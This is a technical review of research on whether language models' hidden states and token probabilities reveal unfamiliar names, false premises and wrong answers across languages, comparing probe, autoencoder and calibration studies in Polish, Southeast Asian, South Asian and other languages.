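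Models use many of the same features across languages. Andrylie and colleagues searched Llama 3.2 1B for features specific to one of 15 languages and found 540 among about two million, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early to middle layers, roughly where the known-name features are in Gemma 2. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports shared features for grammar too. But the Llama search counted only features active on more than 10% of a language's tokens. A feature for familiar names would be active on far fewer, so the results are only indirect evidence about such features.

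Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* describes autoencoders that extract features from Tiny Aya, a small model built for more than 70 languages. They were trained on a balanced mix of text in 61 languages, so they do not depend on English. About 76% of the features were active across scripts. After the model claimed in fluent Thai that Ayutthaya, Thailand's former capital, was an Indian television actress, the team tested whether features for Thai could reveal errors. Across 30 answers, the features were as active on bad answers as on good ones (correlation 0.05). That sample can rule out a strong link but not a weak one. These features identify Thai text, so there was little reason to expect them to respond to false facts. The team did not look for features that mark known names.

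Tiny Aya also comes in four regional variants built on one base, and all four had nearly the same mix of shared and language-specific features. This does not prove that any particular feature survived regional training, because the team trained a separate autoencoder for each variant, so feature 100 in one does not correspond to feature 100 in another. A more direct test would look for Gemma 2 9B's known-name features in the version of SEA-LION v3 made from that model. Nobody appears to have published one.

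### An Arabic trial and a study of Polish models

No published study appears to have repeated the full feature search of Ferrando and colleagues in another language or on a regional model. An informal forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, tries something similar in English and Arabic. It amplified thousands of features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for an invented person, Michael Batkin. In English, this made "basketball" the model's top guess for Batkin's sport. In Arabic, it raised the probability of the word for "ball" from 19% to 28%, but doubling the strength disrupted the prediction.

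The trial covers only three pairs of Arabic names, and "ball" was already the top guess for Batkin. Features active for Jordan alone may also carry facts about Jordan, so amplifying them reveals little about whether the model has a general signal for familiarity. There were 106 features active for three known people and none of the invented ones, but removing them changed the prediction less than removing random features did.

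*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) comes closer to a test on regional models. It covers two Polish model families, Bielik and PLLuM, alongside Gemma 4 and Qwen 3. It uses a probe instead of autoencoder features, so it can detect signs of familiarity in models without an autoencoder. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of a Polish question asking who or what something is. It learns to separate popular Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians from invented ones with a similar number of tokens.

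The table shows the largest model from each family. The third column gives the rank correlation between the probe's score for a real name and the number of views of its Polish Wikipedia page.

| Model | Real against invented names (AUROC) | Correlation with popularity | Answers refused, out of 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 | 0.09 | 779 |
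| Qwen 3 14B | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0 |

The probe worked in every model family. A classifier that used only the letters of each name reached 0.79, so part of the result comes from how invented names look. In the Polish models, scores rose with a writer's popularity, whereas in Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 they were much the same for famous and obscure writers. Two of the PLLuM models are versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B trained further on Polish text. Compared with the original models, the correlation between score and popularity rose from 0.19 to 0.36 for Llama and from 0.10 to 0.28 for Mistral NeMo. Brzezinka attributes the increase to continued pretraining, but the PLLuM models had also been instruction-tuned.

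To test whether the language of the question matters, Brzezinka kept the Polish names and translated the words around them into English. Probes trained on one version kept at least 96% of their AUROC on the other. On names not seen in training, probes on the Bielik models kept 98% to 100%, but those on the two Gemma 4 models kept only 74% to 93%. English wording did not improve Gemma 4's own results, which suggests that its weakness is in knowledge of Polish people and places. The names never changed, so the test does not show what happens when a name appears in a different script.

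Steering also worked in Polish. Brzezinka took the difference between Gemma 4 12B's average hidden states for well-known and unfamiliar athletes, and added it at varying strengths. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering the other way cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model made up fluent biographies for them. Each group had only 42 athletes, and the direction was tested on the same athletes used to compute it, so the figures probably overstate the effect.

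The two Polish models in the table never refused a question, even though their hidden states separated real names from invented ones better than Gemma 4's did. A developer who wants such a model to admit ignorance would have to read the signal with a probe and act on it outside the model. The signal would also have limits, because a model can recognise a name without knowing facts about it. PLLuM 12B gave mostly correct answers about only 25 of 240 real entities. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), an earlier study by the same author, also found that Bielik's internal signals were far better at separating famous names from invented ones than at predicting correct answers.

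### Probes for answerable questions in Southeast Asian languages

In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) covered more languages, built three datasets, and asked whether a model's hidden states show that a question has no valid answer.

| Dataset | Contents | Languages | Test items per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQAParallel | Questions with a true or a false premise | English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer, Lao | 1,200 |
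| SeaRefuse | Questions about real or invented entities | English, Chinese, Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese | About 1,200 |
| TrueFalseMultiLang | True and false statements | English, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese, French, Indonesian, Thai | 6,085 |

For FreshQAParallel, annotators rewrote each question to reverse its premise, so "When did Google release ChatGPT?" is paired with a question about OpenAI. GPT-4o then translated the questions, and linguists checked them. TrueFalseMultiLang is also a translation of an English dataset, so both datasets change the language but keep the subject matter. SeaRefuse uses question sets written in each language, so it includes some local topics.

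The team trained a linear probe for each layer and language on the hidden state at the question's last token, then tested it on every other language with no further labels. The main models were Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Transfer was worst in the lowest layers, peaked in Llama's middle layers and Qwen's upper-middle layers, and declined near the final layers. This fits what Lu and colleagues found in Llama 3.2 3B, where the representations of questions in different languages converge before the model converts its answer back to the question's language.

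Even in layer 19, the best layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, the English probe's accuracy fell from 89% on English questions to 79% on Khmer ones. Khmer probes lost much less accuracy when applied to other languages. Xiao and colleagues conclude that whatever separates the two kinds of question in Khmer is also present in English, while the English probe relies partly on things that Khmer lacks. Another reason for the smaller drop is that probes for languages with little text are less accurate to begin with, so their accuracy has less room to fall.

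Scores were higher on SeaRefuse, where a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B's hidden states identified the right category for 93% to 97% of questions in all five languages. This is encouraging for local subject matter, but GPT-4o made up all the fake names, so the probe could partly be learning what such names look like, as the letters-only classifier did in the Polish study.

An earlier study, *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), had more discouraging results. It trained and tested probes separately in each of 16 languages, on statements such as "The city of Lyon is in France". In Gemma 7B, probe accuracy was 99% in English, 76% in Hindi and 54% in Oriya. In Qwen 1.5 7B, it was 99% in English and 50% in Hindi. These were older models, and nobody checked the machine translations. Some scores were also well below the 50% expected from guessing, such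 as 33% for Burmese in the smallest Qwen model, which suggests a problem with the test as well as a missing signal.

### Aligning Khmer with English

Xiao and colleagues also tried to make Khmer hidden states readable to an English probe, without labelling any Khmer questions or changing the model. Their simpler method, mean shifting, assumes that Khmer hidden states have the same layout as English ones but sit in a different place. It averages the hidden states in each language and adds the difference to every Khmer state before the English probe reads it:

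$$x'_{km} = x_{km} + (\mu_{en} - \mu_{km})$$

Linear projection can also rotate and stretch the Khmer states. Given matrices X of hidden states for the same questions in both languages, one question per row, it finds the matrix W that maps Khmer onto English with the least squared error:

$$W = \arg\min_W \lVert X_{en} - X_{km}W \rVert_F^2 = X_{km}^{+}X_{en}, \qquad x'_{km} = x_{km}W$$

The symbol + marks the pseudo-inverse, which gives a solution even when there are fewer questions than dimensions. There were fewer here, so many different matrices would have fitted the training questions. The method still worked on new questions from the same dataset after learning from a few hundred translated examples.

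Mean shifting helped most in layers that a developer would have little reason to use. The table shows the average accuracy of probes in a test with English, Thai and Chinese. In the last column, the means used for shifting come from unrelated questions in each language, so the method does not need translations.

| Layer | No alignment | Mean shift from translated questions | Mean shift from unrelated questions |
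|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.1% | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 66.3% | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| 17 | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.0% |
| 18 | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.6% |

Khmer and Lao had more room for improvement but were not in this comparison. Across all eight languages, linear projection brought accuracy almost up to that of probes trained on the language itself. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the best result for Khmer was 88.2%, from a probe trained on Malay, and the best for Lao was 86.6%, from a probe trained on Thai. Both results were higher than those of probes trained on the language itself. They may slightly overstate accuracy because they are the best of many combinations of layer and language, but they show that the model had a usable signal in Khmer and Lao.

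After projection, Khmer probes also scored higher on other languages than on Khmer itself. Xiao and colleagues suggest that projection removes details irrelevant to the task. As evidence, they found that it took 116 dimensions to capture 95% of the variation in English hidden states, but only 87 after projection onto Khmer. The model may also represent English questions more clearly, which would make them easier for any adequate probe.

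Further training can also help. The team trained Qwen 2.5 7B to translate questions from Khmer into English, without labels showing which questions had valid answers. Average probe accuracy across the eight languages then rose by 2.3 points to 88% in the best layer.

### What the models do with the signal

A model may fail to challenge a false premise when it answers, even if a probe succeeds. Xiao and colleagues measured how well two chat models handled false-premise questions, first without a hint that the premise might be false and then with one.

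| Language | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7B with hint | Qwen 2.5 72B | 72B with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.6% | 41.5% | 58.5% | 72.1% |
| Vietnamese | 19.7% | 44.2% | 61.9% | 68.0% |
| Khmer | 8.2% | 11.6% | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| Lao | 0.7% | 2.0% | 31.3% | 38.1% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 147 questions, so the 7B model went from one correct response in Lao to three. The larger model did far better, but even with the hint it responded correctly to fewer than two in five Lao questions.

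Xiao and colleagues take the gains as evidence that models contain information about false premises that they fail to use. But the test contained only questions with false premises, so a model that became more likely to reject any question would also have improved. A fair test of a warning system would include questions with true premises and count how many the model wrongly rejects. The Lao results also show that a warning helps little if the model cannot respond to it well. In that case, a developer might do better to withhold the answer or look it up elsewhere.

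### Answerable questions and known answers

Xiao and colleagues fixed their labels when they wrote the questions. They count a question as unanswerable if its premise is false or its subject is invented, regardless of the model's knowledge. A question about a real but obscure district in Laos would count as answerable even if the model had never encountered the name. A detector trained on these labels could classify every question correctly and still fail to flag a made-up answer about the district. Ferrando and colleagues labelled entities by testing the model, so they would have labelled the district unknown.

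The fixed labels also make the drop from 89% to 79% harder to interpret. A model can detect the false premise in "When did Google release ChatGPT?" only if it can retrieve the fact that OpenAI released it. If it cannot retrieve that fact when the question is in Khmer, its hidden state may contain no signal for a probe to detect. The ten-point drop could therefore reflect both poor transfer of the probe to Khmer and weaker factual recall in Khmer. The gains from projection suggest that poor transfer accounts for a good part of it. To measure the rest, researchers would have to test the model in Khmer on the underlying facts, such as who released ChatGPT, and compare the probe's accuracy on questions where the model recalls the fact with its accuracy on the others.

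## Hidden-state probes that predict wrong answers

Xiao and colleagues trained their probes to detect questions with no valid answer, but most users want to know whether the answer they just received is right. A probe that predicts this is trained on the model's own answers, labelled right or wrong. The same question can therefore have different labels in different languages, because the model may answer it correctly in one and incorrectly in another.

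Even if a probe trained on Bengali answers works in Bengali, one trained only on English answers may not, so the two cases need separate tests.

Four studies have tested such probes outside English. All four use general-purpose models such as Llama and Qwen, and most of their questions are translations from English, so they provide evidence about the language of the question but very little about local subject matter and none about regional models.

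### An experiment in five languages

Datta and colleagues tested four chat models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B. They built a dataset, mTREx, from facts in Wikipedia, with questions about the capital of a place (2,500 questions), the country a place is in (2,500) and a place's official language (2,374). GPT-4o-mini translated the facts from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, with an error in roughly one case in ten. The team added about 2,500 science and 2,500 humanities questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual set of four-option exam questions that does not cover Urdu. The models often replied in English to questions in other languages, so the team instructed them in the prompts to answer in the question's language.

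The main detector is a probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. It takes as input the output of either the attention part or the fully connected part of the model's final layer, recorded when the model produces the first token of its answer. The two versions gave similar results, and the figures below are for the fully connected version. Each combination of model, test and language had its own probe, trained on 80% of the answers and tested on the other 20%.

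The other two detectors use only the text of the model's answers and need no labels. SelfCheckGPT compares the wording of the main answer with that of 20 sampled answers, and semantic entropy compares the meanings of the samples.

### Training and testing in the same language

The table shows averages over the four models.

| Test | Measure | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
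| Capitals | Model's accuracy | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Capitals | Probe's AUROC | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Country | Model's accuracy | 78% | 51% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Country | Probe's AUROC | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Official language | Model's accuracy | 81% | 74% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Official language | Probe's AUROC | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Science | Model's accuracy | 61% | 54% | 42% | 42% | – |
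| Science | Probe's AUROC | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | – |
| Humanities | Model's accuracy | 66% | 56% | 46% | 42% | – |
| Humanities | Probe's AUROC | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | – |

The models got only 26% of capitals right in Urdu, but the probes could still rank right answers above wrong ones fairly well. On official languages they did so slightly better in Urdu than in English. Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors suffer much less than models do when a language has little training text. To measure the difference, they define a task performance to hallucination ratio, or TPHR, for each language L:

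$$TPHR(L) = \log_{10}\left(\frac{|Accuracy(EN) - Accuracy(L)|}{|AUROC(EN) - AUROC(L)|}\right)$$

Both quantities are on a scale of 0 to 100. On capitals in Urdu, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell by 55 points, from 69 to 14, and the probe's AUROC fell by 11, from 82 to 71. The ratio of these drops is 5, so TPHR is 0.70. A TPHR of 0 means that accuracy and AUROC changed by the same amount, and a TPHR of 1 means that accuracy changed ten times as much.

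This measure makes the probes look more stable than they are. Accuracy can fall to zero, but a useless detector still has an AUROC of 50, so a probe that starts at 79 can fall by only 29 points. Small changes in AUROC also produce very large ratios. The highest TPHR for any one model, 1.71, comes from Mistral 24B on capitals in Bengali, where accuracy fell by 51 points and AUROC changed by one. The standard error of these AUROC scores is about two points, so that ratio could easily have been much smaller. The formula also ignores the direction of each change, and in this case AUROC had gone up.

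A fairer comparison measures how much of its above-chance performance each one lost. Datta and colleagues do not report this, so the table below is a new calculation from their scores for individual models. It assumes that chance is 50 for AUROC, 25% for accuracy on four-option questions and zero for accuracy on factual questions. Zero is slightly too low for questions about countries and official languages, which a model can sometimes guess correctly.

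| Test and language | Above-chance accuracy lost by the models | Above-chance AUROC lost by the probes |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Bengali | 63% | 20% |
| Capitals, Urdu | 67% | 30% |
| Country, Bengali | 64% | 4% |
| Country, Urdu | 65% | 14% |
| Official language, Bengali | 62% | 5% |
| Official language, Urdu | 53% | none (7% gain) |
| Science, Bengali | 53% | 48% |
| Humanities, Bengali | 60% | 57% |

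The conclusion holds for the factual questions, though less strongly than the TPHR values suggest. On the exam questions it does not hold, because the probes lost nearly as much as the models did. For Llama 3.3 70B on humanities questions in Bengali, the probe lost 39% and the model lost 31%.

Lucky guesses explain part of the drop on exam questions. Suppose a model either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random. If it gets 66% right, about 17% of its right answers are lucky, and if it gets 42% right, about 46% are. No detector can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the best possible AUROC falls from 0.91 to 0.77, losing about a third of its margin above chance. The probes lost more than half of that margin on humanities questions in Bengali, so guessing is unlikely to explain the whole drop. It probably does for Mistral 7B, which got 26% of those questions right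 and whose probe had an AUROC of 0.51.

Some of the high scores on factual questions are also uncertain. Mistral 7B answered only 5% of the country questions correctly in Bengali, so the test set had about 25 correct answers. The probe's AUROC on these questions was 0.83, but its standard error was more than twice the usual size.

Datta and colleagues suggest that the probes work across languages because their task is easier. A model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, while a probe chooses between two labels. As evidence, they measured the entropy of both choices, meaning how widely probability is spread over the options. For the first token of an answer about capitals, Mistral 24B's entropy rose from 0.33 in English to 1.76 in Urdu. The probes' entropy varied much less between languages.

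This is weak evidence, because entropy measures how decisive a classifier is, not how often it is right. The probe for Mistral 7B on country questions in Bengali had an entropy of only 0.09, but 95% of the answers were wrong, so a detector that confidently labelled every answer wrong would have similarly low entropy and be correct 95% of the time. The models' entropy also doesn't always rise when accuracy falls. For Llama 3.1 8B on capitals, entropy was 0.45 in English and 0.46 in Hindi, although accuracy fell from 74% to 32%.

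On average, the probes beat both sampling methods on every test in every language. On the Bengali capitals test, AUROC was 0.74 for the probes, 0.66 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.61 for semantic entropy. On humanities questions in Bengali, it was 0.62, 0.53 and 0.56, respectively. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on about 2,000 labelled answers in each language.

The SelfCheckGPT scores also look less reliable than the paper suggests. The paper reports that changing the number of samples made almost no difference. But for Mistral 7B on English capitals, the AUROC was 0.71 with 20 samples, while the appendix gives an average of 0.58 over runs with 10, 15 and 20 samples.

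### Probes trained on English answers

Datta and colleagues then trained probes on English answers alone and tested them on the other languages. They also trained probes on answers in all the languages together. The table compares the AUROC of the three approaches, again averaged over the four models.

| Test and language | Trained on the same language | Trained on all languages | Trained on English only |
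|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Bengali | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Capitals, Urdu | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Country, German | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Official language, Urdu | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Science, German | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Science, Bengali | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Humanities, Bengali | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

On factual questions, most English-trained probes were barely better than chance. Training on a mix of languages fixed the problem, but it did no better than training on the target language alone, even with up to five times as many labelled answers. The paper calls the required supervision modest, but it does not test whether fewer than about 2,000 labelled answers per language would be enough.

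SelfCheckGPT, a sampling method, matched or beat the English-trained probes on all three factual tests in all four languages. A developer with no labels in the target language would therefore have done better with sampling on these factual questions. On the exam questions, the English-trained probes were better in every case.

Datta and colleagues use an invented case to illustrate how a probe trained on English can fail in another language. Suppose a hidden state is a single number. In English, wrong answers cluster around −5 and right ones around 5, while in Urdu, wrong answers cluster around 10 and right ones around −10. Right and wrong answers are easy to separate within each language, but a rule learned from English would misjudge almost every Urdu answer. In the actual experiments, English-trained probes mostly scored an AUROC a little above the chance level of 0.5 on factual questions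 in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. A reversed signal would have pushed AUROC towards zero, so the pattern the probes learned in English seems to have been largely unrelated to the one in those languages, rather than reversed.

A shortage of training text cannot be the only cause, because German has plenty. On country questions in German, AUROC was 0.90 when the probe was trained on German and 0.57 when it was trained on English. On science questions in German, AUROC was nearly the same with either training language.

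The form of the answers might explain this. In every language, the model starts its answers to the exam questions with a letter from A to D, but its answers to the country questions start with a word that depends on the language, such as "United" in English and "Vereinigte" in German. The model uses the final layer's hidden state to choose that word, so a probe that reads this state may partly learn which answers tend to be right. That would work well within one language, especially on a test with few possible answers, but would fail in a language where the words are different. Datta and colleagues do not test this possibility.

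### A probe trained on French answers

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, had much more success without labels in the target language. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in English, French, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. They used up to 5,237 questions per language from MKQA, a set of English questions translated by humans. They also used 4,215 Global-MMLU questions that make sense without their answer options, so the models had to write an answer instead of picking a letter.

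GPT-4.1 and its smaller version graded the answers and agreed with native speakers on 90% of a small sample. In Japanese, however, they rejected more than a third of the answers native speakers had accepted, so the Japanese results are less certain.

The probe combines the hidden states of all L layers in three steps:

$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{e^{w_\ell}}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} e^{w_k}}, \qquad \bar{h} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \alpha_\ell\, h^{(\ell)}, \qquad \hat{p} = \sigma(v^\top \bar{h} + b)$$

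The first step converts each layer ℓ's learned number w into a weight α, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. The second step uses these weights to average the layers' hidden states h into a single vector. The third step multiplies that vector by learned numbers v, adds a constant b, and applies the function σ to get a confidence between 0 and 1.

Kyriakou and colleagues trained one version on the last token of the question and another on the last token of the answer. They used French as the main training language so that they could test on Spanish, a close relative, and English, the language that dominates most models' training. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B on MKQA, using the last token of the answer.

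| Language tested | AUROC, trained on French | AUROC, trained on the same language | ECE, trained on French |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.16 |

In Spanish and Russian, the French-trained probe ranked answers about as well as probes trained on those languages. Performance was worse in Polish, with a lower AUROC and twice the calibration error of French. On the Global-MMLU questions, AUROC was 0.78 in French and between 0.72 and 0.75 in the other five languages.

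The paper finds that ranking generally gets worse as the training and test languages become less similar, but results for individual pairs can be erratic. On MKQA in Japanese, the probe for Qwen3 8B scored 0.64 after training on French and 0.78 after training on English. For Llama 3.1 8B, the order was reversed, with 0.77 after French and 0.64 after English. A developer therefore could not safely choose a training language from similarity alone.

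Calibration behaved differently from ranking. Kyriakou and colleagues link the calibration errors mainly to differences in the model's accuracy between languages. If a model is right less often in Russian than in French, a probe that has learned the French success rate will be overconfident in Russian. This difference in accuracy cannot explain the worst case in Spanish. Llama 3.1 8B got 27% of MKQA questions right in French and 24% in Spanish, but the French-trained probe's ECE rose from 0.11 to 0.54, even though its AUROC in Spanish was still 0.77.

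A shift in the hidden states could produce this result. If every Spanish hidden state differed from its French counterpart by the same vector, every score would rise or fall by the same amount before being converted to a confidence value. The order of the answers, and therefore AUROC, would stay the same, but the confidence values could be badly wrong. Mean shifting, which Xiao and colleagues used for Khmer, might correct them without any Spanish labels. It could not repair the loss of ranking in Polish, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

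Qwen3 8B's average token probability, which needs no training, sometimes predicted wrong answers about as well as the probe or better. On MKQA in Spanish, it had an AUROC of 0.81, and the probe had 0.82. In Japanese, it also scored 0.81, well above the French-trained probe. The probe's main advantage was calibration. In Spanish, its ECE was 0.20, compared with 0.61 for the token probabilities.

To find out which layers mattered, Kyriakou and colleagues disabled three neighbouring layers at a time. Disabling middle layers hurt results most. Disabling late layers sometimes improved results in languages other than French, perhaps because the probe had learned French-specific details from those layers. Yet a probe that gave every layer the same weight did about as well as one that learned its weights. The paper's explanation is that neighbouring layers hold similar information, so the probe can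 recover the signal from a plain average.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies include Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model cannot explain the whole difference. Kyriakou and colleagues' probe for this model, trained on English MKQA answers, scored between 0.72 and 0.76 in French, Spanish, Polish and Russian. Datta and colleagues' probes for the same model, trained on English answers to their factual questions, scored 0.67, 0.53 and 0.65 on the three German tests.

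The difference plausibly comes mainly from the choice of layers, though neither study tests this directly. Datta and colleagues read only the final layer, where the model has already converted its answer into a word of the question's language. They chose it because earlier work had found no benefit from other layers, but a layer that works well within one language may work poorly for transfer between languages. Kyriakou and colleagues included the middle layers, where the probes of Xiao and colleagues also transferred best. The learned weights are probably unimportant, since equal weights worked about as well.

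The choice of token may matter too. Datta and colleagues read the first token of the answer, before the model has written the rest, while Kyriakou and colleagues got their best results from the last token. Datta and colleagues also tested averaging the final layer over up to ten answer tokens on their three smaller models. This raised the English-trained probes' scores from about 0.55 to 0.70 on country questions in German, but left them at about 0.55 on official-language questions in Bengali.

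However, probing at the end of the answer does not seem to be essential. An English-trained probe on the last token of the question scored 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B on MKQA in English and between 0.63 and 0.69 in the other five languages. The signal was weak, but it hardly depended on the language. This fits the idea that the choice of layers matters more than the choice of token.

The six languages in *Shared Doubt* also all have a fair amount of training text, while Bengali and Urdu have much less. This difference probably widened the gap, but it cannot explain the poor German results. Another possible cause is that each mTREx probe learned from a single type of question, such as questions about capitals, and could have picked up shortcuts that are not available in a more varied set like MKQA.

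A researcher could separate most of these explanations by training an English probe on each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using its answers to mTREx, and testing every probe in German and Bengali. If the middle-layer probes transferred well to both languages, the final layer would be the cause. If they worked only in German, the amount of training text would be the more likely cause.

### Answers that the model did not write

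*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports higher scores than either study, including in Bengali and in Amharic, which has very little text online. Its detector summarises the hidden states at 32 depths with statistics such as their size and spread, then passes these to a small transformer network and then to a group of classifiers that vote. The table shows its AUROC for Mistral 7B on two question-answering datasets.

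| Language | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Bengali | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Amharic | 0.79 | 0.76 |

These scores measure something different, because Mistral 7B did not write the answers. Alvi and colleagues took labeled English answers, translated them with Gemini 2.5 Flash and kept the labels. They then ran the detector on Mistral's hidden states as the model processed the translated text. A false statement is still false in Amharic, so the labels can be correct. But they do not show whether Mistral would have answered the question correctly in Amharic, which a warning system needs to predict.

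Another weakness of the TriviaQA test is that every right answer comes from the dataset's answer key and every wrong one comes from Gemma 2 2B, a small model. A detector could score well by picking up Gemma's writing style rather than whether an answer is true. Translation might blur that difference in style, which would lower scores in other languages for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

The paper also does not state which languages the detector was trained on before it was tested in Amharic. If the training data included Amharic answers, the score of 0.79 measures performance in a language the detector had already seen. If the data was only in English, the score would be the strongest evidence so far of transfer to a low-resource language, subject to the doubts about the answers.

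### Questions that mix Hindi and English

Many people in India type in Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English within a sentence. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) tests whether probes trained on Hindi or English work on Hinglish, using Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each question comes with a passage that contains the answer, so an error is a failure of reading or writing rather than of memory.

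Singh could not obtain natural Hinglish questions, so he or she made 2,242 artificial ones by replacing about 40% of the content words in Hindi questions and passages with English translations from a dictionary, leaving the Hindi grammar in place. Real users mix the languages less mechanically, and many write Hindi in Latin letters, which could change the hidden states more than these substitutions do.

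On the Hinglish questions, probes trained on English scored between 0.88 and 0.94, and probes trained on Hindi scored between 0.94 and 0.99. The Hindi probes scored higher for every model and token position. But the Hinglish questions are edited versions of the questions the Hindi probes were trained on, so those probes may have learned which specific questions the model tends to get wrong. The English probes had a smaller advantage of the same kind, because about half of the Hinglish questions have an English counterpart in the training set.

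The highest score, 0.99, is for Mistral 7B, which answered fewer than 1% of the Hinglish questions correctly, so there were at most about 22 right answers to rank against the wrong ones. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are more reliable because it answered 24% correctly. Its English-trained probes scored 0.90 at the end of the prompt and 0.92 at the end of the answer.

The probes trained on English scored higher on Hinglish questions than on English ones, where the best scores were between 0.77 and 0.84. Right and wrong answers must have been unusually easy to tell apart in Hinglish, possibly because of the grading. Singh counted an answer as right if it shared enough words with the reference answer, so a true answer in English would count as wrong if the reference was in Hindi. Datta and colleagues found that models often reply in English to questions in other languages. Such replies would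 help explain why Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 61% in English to below 1% in Hindi and Hinglish, even though it was given the answer each time. The probes may then have been partly detecting which language the model was answering in. Grading a sample of the answers by hand would show how much this affected the scores.

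## Token probabilities and calibration by language

A model computes a probability for every token it writes, so a developer can turn these probabilities into a confidence score without training a probe. Studies that compare these scores across languages, like the probe studies, mostly test general-purpose models on translated questions, so they provide almost no evidence about local knowledge or regional models.

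### Letters, words and token counts

On a multiple-choice question, the model can answer with a single letter. It gives each letter k a raw score z, called a logit, and the developer turns the four logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j \in \{A,B,C,D\}} e^{z_j}}$$

The model's confidence is the highest of the four probabilities. The letter A is one token whether the question is in Lao or English, so the number of tokens a script needs does not directly affect this score.

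When the model writes an answer in its own words, the developer has to combine the probabilities of all T tokens. Multiplying them gives the probability P of the whole answer. Taking their geometric mean gives an average probability per token, M:

$$P = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad M = P^{1/T}$$

Token counts can distort both the product of a answer's token probabilities (P) and their geometric mean (M). Suppose a model gives the first token of a name a probability of 0.5 and each later token 0.98. If the name takes two tokens in English, P is 0.49 and M is 0.70. If it takes eight tokens in Lao, P is 0.43 but M is 0.90, which suggests high confidence even though the model is just as uncertain about the first token. If the model instead gives every token 0.9, M is 0.90 in both languages, but P falls from 0.81 in English to 0.43 in Lao. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because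 studies of free-form answers do not separate token counts from other differences between languages.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested 23 models in seven high-resource languages. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of the answer letters were the best calibrated of the signals compared, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.11. When some of the instruction-tuned models answered without seeing the options, the average token probability had an ECE of 0.54. The two figures come from different sets of models, and questions are harder without options, but the difference is large. Terranova and colleagues suggest that token probabilities in free text reflect how fluent the text is more than whether it is correct.

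On maths problems, this score can change very little when the model makes more errors. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write out solutions to 250 problems in each of eight languages. The last column below, calculated for this report, adds ECE to accuracy. The sum equals average confidence if the model is overconfident across the whole range of scores.

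| Language | Problems solved | ECE of average token probability | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 0.19 | 85% |
| French | 45% | 0.40 | 85% |
| Japanese | 44% | 0.40 | 84% |
| Thai | 36% | 0.48 | 85% |
| Bengali | 14% | 0.73 | 87% |

The model solved about a fifth as many problems in Bengali as in English, but its confidence apparently did not fall. The confidence score may still rank answers well within a language, as it did for Qwen3 8B in experiments by Kyriakou and colleagues.

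### Confidence that falls less than accuracy

In *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (2022), Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues fine-tuned two older models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English examples. The models were usually worse calibrated in other languages, especially those with little training text or with grammar unlike that of English. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, XLM-R's expected calibration error was 0.07 in English and 0.19 in Swahili.

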